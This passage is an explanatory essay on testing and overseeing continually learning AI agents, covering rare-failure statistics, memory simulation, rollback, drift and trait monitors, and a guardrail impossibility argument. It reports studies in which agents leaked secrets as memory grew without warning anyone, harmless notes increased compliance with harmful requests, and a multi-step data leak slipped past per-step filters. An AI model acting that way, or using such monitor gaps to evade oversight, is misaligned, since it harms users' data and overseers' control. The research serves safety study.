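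A single bad trajectory proves that a system can reach a dangerous state, but a set of good trajectories can easily miss a rare failure. Suppose one history in 5,000 leads to a dangerous habit. The chance that all 200 simulated careers miss it is (1 − 1/5,000)²⁰⁰, or about 96%. Among 10,000 real copies, we would expect two to develop the habit, and the chance that at least one does is about 86%. A clean simulation followed by a real failure would therefore not be surprising, even if the invented offices were perfectly realistic.

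Attackers make this worse because they can search for the one history in 5,000 that teaches a copy a bad habit, and the copy may keep that habit long after they have left. However, if evaluators reached a bad trajectory only by feeding the copy months of bizarre requests, they have shown that the danger exists but not that ordinary offices are likely to encounter it.

### Months of memories are hard to fake

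All of this assumes that evaluators can convincingly simulate the experience a system would accumulate in deployment. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, drawing on the researcher Alex Mallen, argues that this is doubtful because real memories depend on one another.

After six months in the billing office, for example, a copy may have a rule about checking one supplier's deliveries. It wrote the rule after a shipment went missing in March, relaxed it in May when a manager complained about delays, and now treats that complaint as a precedent for other suppliers. A tester could write these three notes in an afternoon, but a real memory contains thousands of such links, some to events the copy itself caused, and the copy may have learned something dangerous from a link that no tester thought to invent.

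A sandbox partly answers the objection, because it lets the copy build its own memory instead of receiving a finished one. But the simulated office then has to stay believable for months. Researchers are building tools for such long tests. *SCLATE* (2026) provides software for running learning agents over many sessions, and in *AhaBench* (2026) an agent runs a vending business for a simulated year. One model finished the year $495 ahead but averaged a $10 loss over the year, so testing only the final result would have hidden a bad stretch. *AhaBench* measures business performance, and nobody has yet run comparable year-long simulations to measure safety.

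Evaluators can also use real records. Al-Tawaha and colleagues found lower failure rates on the Enron emails than in their invented offices, but the same upward trend and the same ranking of memory designs. Invented histories may therefore be good enough for comparing designs, but less good for predicting how many copies will fail. A drawback of recorded emails is that the people who wrote them can't react to what the assistant does.

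After release, an operator can start a test from the agent's real memory and simulate only the future. *Architecting AgentOps Needs CHANGE* (2026) proposes that when an agent seems to be drifting, the operator should duplicate it and expose the duplicate to possible future situations in a sandbox. This would suit the billing copy well, but it can't help a developer decide whether to release the assistant.

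### Making systems easier to predict

Developers could build systems whose learning is easier to predict instead of waiting for better tests. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest update rules that shrink differences between copies. Suppose each update keeps only 90% of the existing difference between two copies, while their new experiences add at most one unit. The copies can then never be more than ten units apart, however long they work. But the same rule makes them forget, and after 20 updates only about 12% of any one lesson's effect is left. An assistant that forgets its office's habits in a month is not very useful, even if its learning is predictable.

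Another suggestion is to limit how much experience a copy can accumulate, so that it never goes beyond the period over which evaluators can predict its behaviour. The memory design that favoured recent material gives this some support, because its failure rate stayed nearly flat.

A third suggestion is to pause a copy or roll it back automatically when a monitor can no longer predict its behavior. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested automatic rollback on simulated upgrades to robots and similar agents, after disturbances such as noisy sensors and delayed movements. Rollback succeeded in about 80% of attempts. This figure is only a rough guide, because the disturbances came from the agents' surroundings and not from anything they had learned, but a failure rate of about one in five means rollback needs a second safeguard.

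Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, tested an agent that wrote itself a new rule when it failed at something. Software outside the agent's control decided whether to keep each rule. Where possible, the software replayed up to three past failures and two past successes with the rule in place. It kept the rule only if a failure improved and nothing else got noticeably worse. Of the 383 rules it rejected after a replay, 211 had fixed the original problem but damaged something that used to work, so an agent that checked only the original problem would have kept them.

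The gate checked whether the agent did its tasks reliably, not whether it was safe. It could also check safety if the cases it replays included harmful requests that the agent had correctly refused. But with so few cases per rule, it would still miss many safety problems.

### Drift limits and checks inside the model

Barez's proposals overlap with these. One of them, a limit on drift from the evaluated state, requires a way to measure that drift. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) calibrates a method for doing so. Kaplan first compared two samples from an unchanged model, which should show no difference, and then trained two small models on medical advice with a known share of harmful answers. The method could detect changes of a few percentage points. A single score for all the questions would have missed the drift, which was concentrated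 in particular kinds of behaviour.

One of the models reasons before it answers, and its answers hardly changed until 90% of its training data was harmful, although internal measurements shifted steadily. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the answers shifted too. An operator who measured drift only with reasoning on would have passed this model, and the problem would have appeared if they later turned reasoning off to save money.

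This supports another of Barez's ideas, checking a model's internal mechanisms as well as its behaviour. Barez compares this to checking that a car's brakes are still connected while the engine rebuilds itself. If researchers knew which internal features produce refusals, they could check those features after every update and might notice damage before it affected any answers.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tried a simpler version on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They found patterns of internal activity associated with seven traits, such as honesty and power-seeking, and measured them every ten training steps. On training data new to the monitor, it missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the safe ones. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, it gave its warning before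 or just as the model's answers crossed the danger threshold.

Their results are also evidence against a drift limit based on distance alone. Two training runs of one model moved equally far along the main direction of change, but one gave misaligned answers 4% of the time and the other 29%. The monitor needed all seven traits to tell them apart. It may also need recalibrating for a different model or training method. The researchers trained the models in short bursts, not through months of work. A copy that learns by writing notes never changes its weights, so a tester would have to take the readings while the model was using its notes, and neither study tried this.

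Barez also proposes keeping the parts of a system that produce safe behaviour separate from the parts that learn. An assistant with fixed weights and changeable notes already has a crude form of this separation, but that isn't enough to keep it safe. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, harmless notes made agents carry out harmful requests more often, even though the weights stayed the same.

Update logs, the remaining technical proposal, would help an operator find out why a copy had changed. In their survey of self-evolving agents, Chen and colleagues recommend recording each update with the reasons for accepting it, so that a reviewer can see whether a series of sensible choices has added up to drift. *DriftGuard* (2026) tries to trace possible drift to a specific retrieved memory while the agent is working.

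### Whether filters are enough

Pacchiardi and colleagues don't think output filters make trajectory evaluation unnecessary, even though a filter can block harmful outputs however the system came to produce them. They do think filters remain useful against things that learning doesn't affect, such as toxic language.

Filters that judge one step at a time can miss violations even within a single task. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes an agent that reads confidential customer emails, saves them to a file and then sends a report outside the company. Each step can look acceptable, but together they leak data. The paper's monitor, which tracked what the agent had already seen and done, caught 95% of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance. A keyword filter caught 45%, and a language model judging each step separately caught 53%. The test had only 72 runs, and it somewhat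 favoured the monitor because similar rules defined the violations and supplied the monitor's inputs. The results still show that a filter may need a record of earlier steps.

A mathematical result may seem to settle the matter. In June 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, announced that its scientist Apostol Vassilev had proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible attack by prompt. The argument in Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem:

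1. Take the statement that no program of length *n* or less can print a certain forbidden prompt. There are only finitely many short programs and infinitely many forbidden prompts, so the statement is true of some prompts.
2. Suppose a checker could confirm this statement for one of them. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until the checker accepted one, and print that prompt.
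3. If *n* is large, this search program is itself shorter than *n*. It has printed a prompt that no program so short can print, which is a contradiction. The checker can therefore never confirm the statement.

Vassilev concludes that some forbidden prompts will get past any guardrails. This needs a further step, because the unprovable statement is about the length of the shortest program that could print the prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful. A filter that blocked every prompt would be unusable, but it would let no forbidden prompt through.

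In the proof, the AI and its guardrails stay fixed while the attacker tries new prompts, so the result would apply equally to a frozen model and doesn't show that learning makes a system less safe. NIST's advice is to keep searching for new attacks, keep updating the guardrails, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly. Operators of learning copies have a further reason to do this, because an attacker can also change the copy itself. For example, Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a series of innocent-looking chemistry lessons that gradually make a copy more willing to help with something dangerous.

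### Whether readable memory is enough

A more promising objection is that developers can avoid the problem by letting copies learn only through a limited number of readable notes. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* expresses the hope that the original evaluation would then remain a reasonable guide.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested agents of this kind, which keep their memory in plain text files. In each of 20 software tasks, the memory held a note the agent had written earlier, and an agent that followed the note carelessly would expose a password or similar secret. The researchers then added up to 20,000 tokens of routine, unrelated work to the memory. In all seven combinations of model and software tested, the agents leaked secrets more often as the memory grew, and none pointed out the danger.

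A person could read 20,000 tokens in about an hour, but the added text was harmless, so reading the notes would not have made the effect easy to foresee. Keeping the memory small would have helped more. Before release, a developer could run the same tests with memories of several sizes and set the limit at a size where the failure rate is still acceptable.
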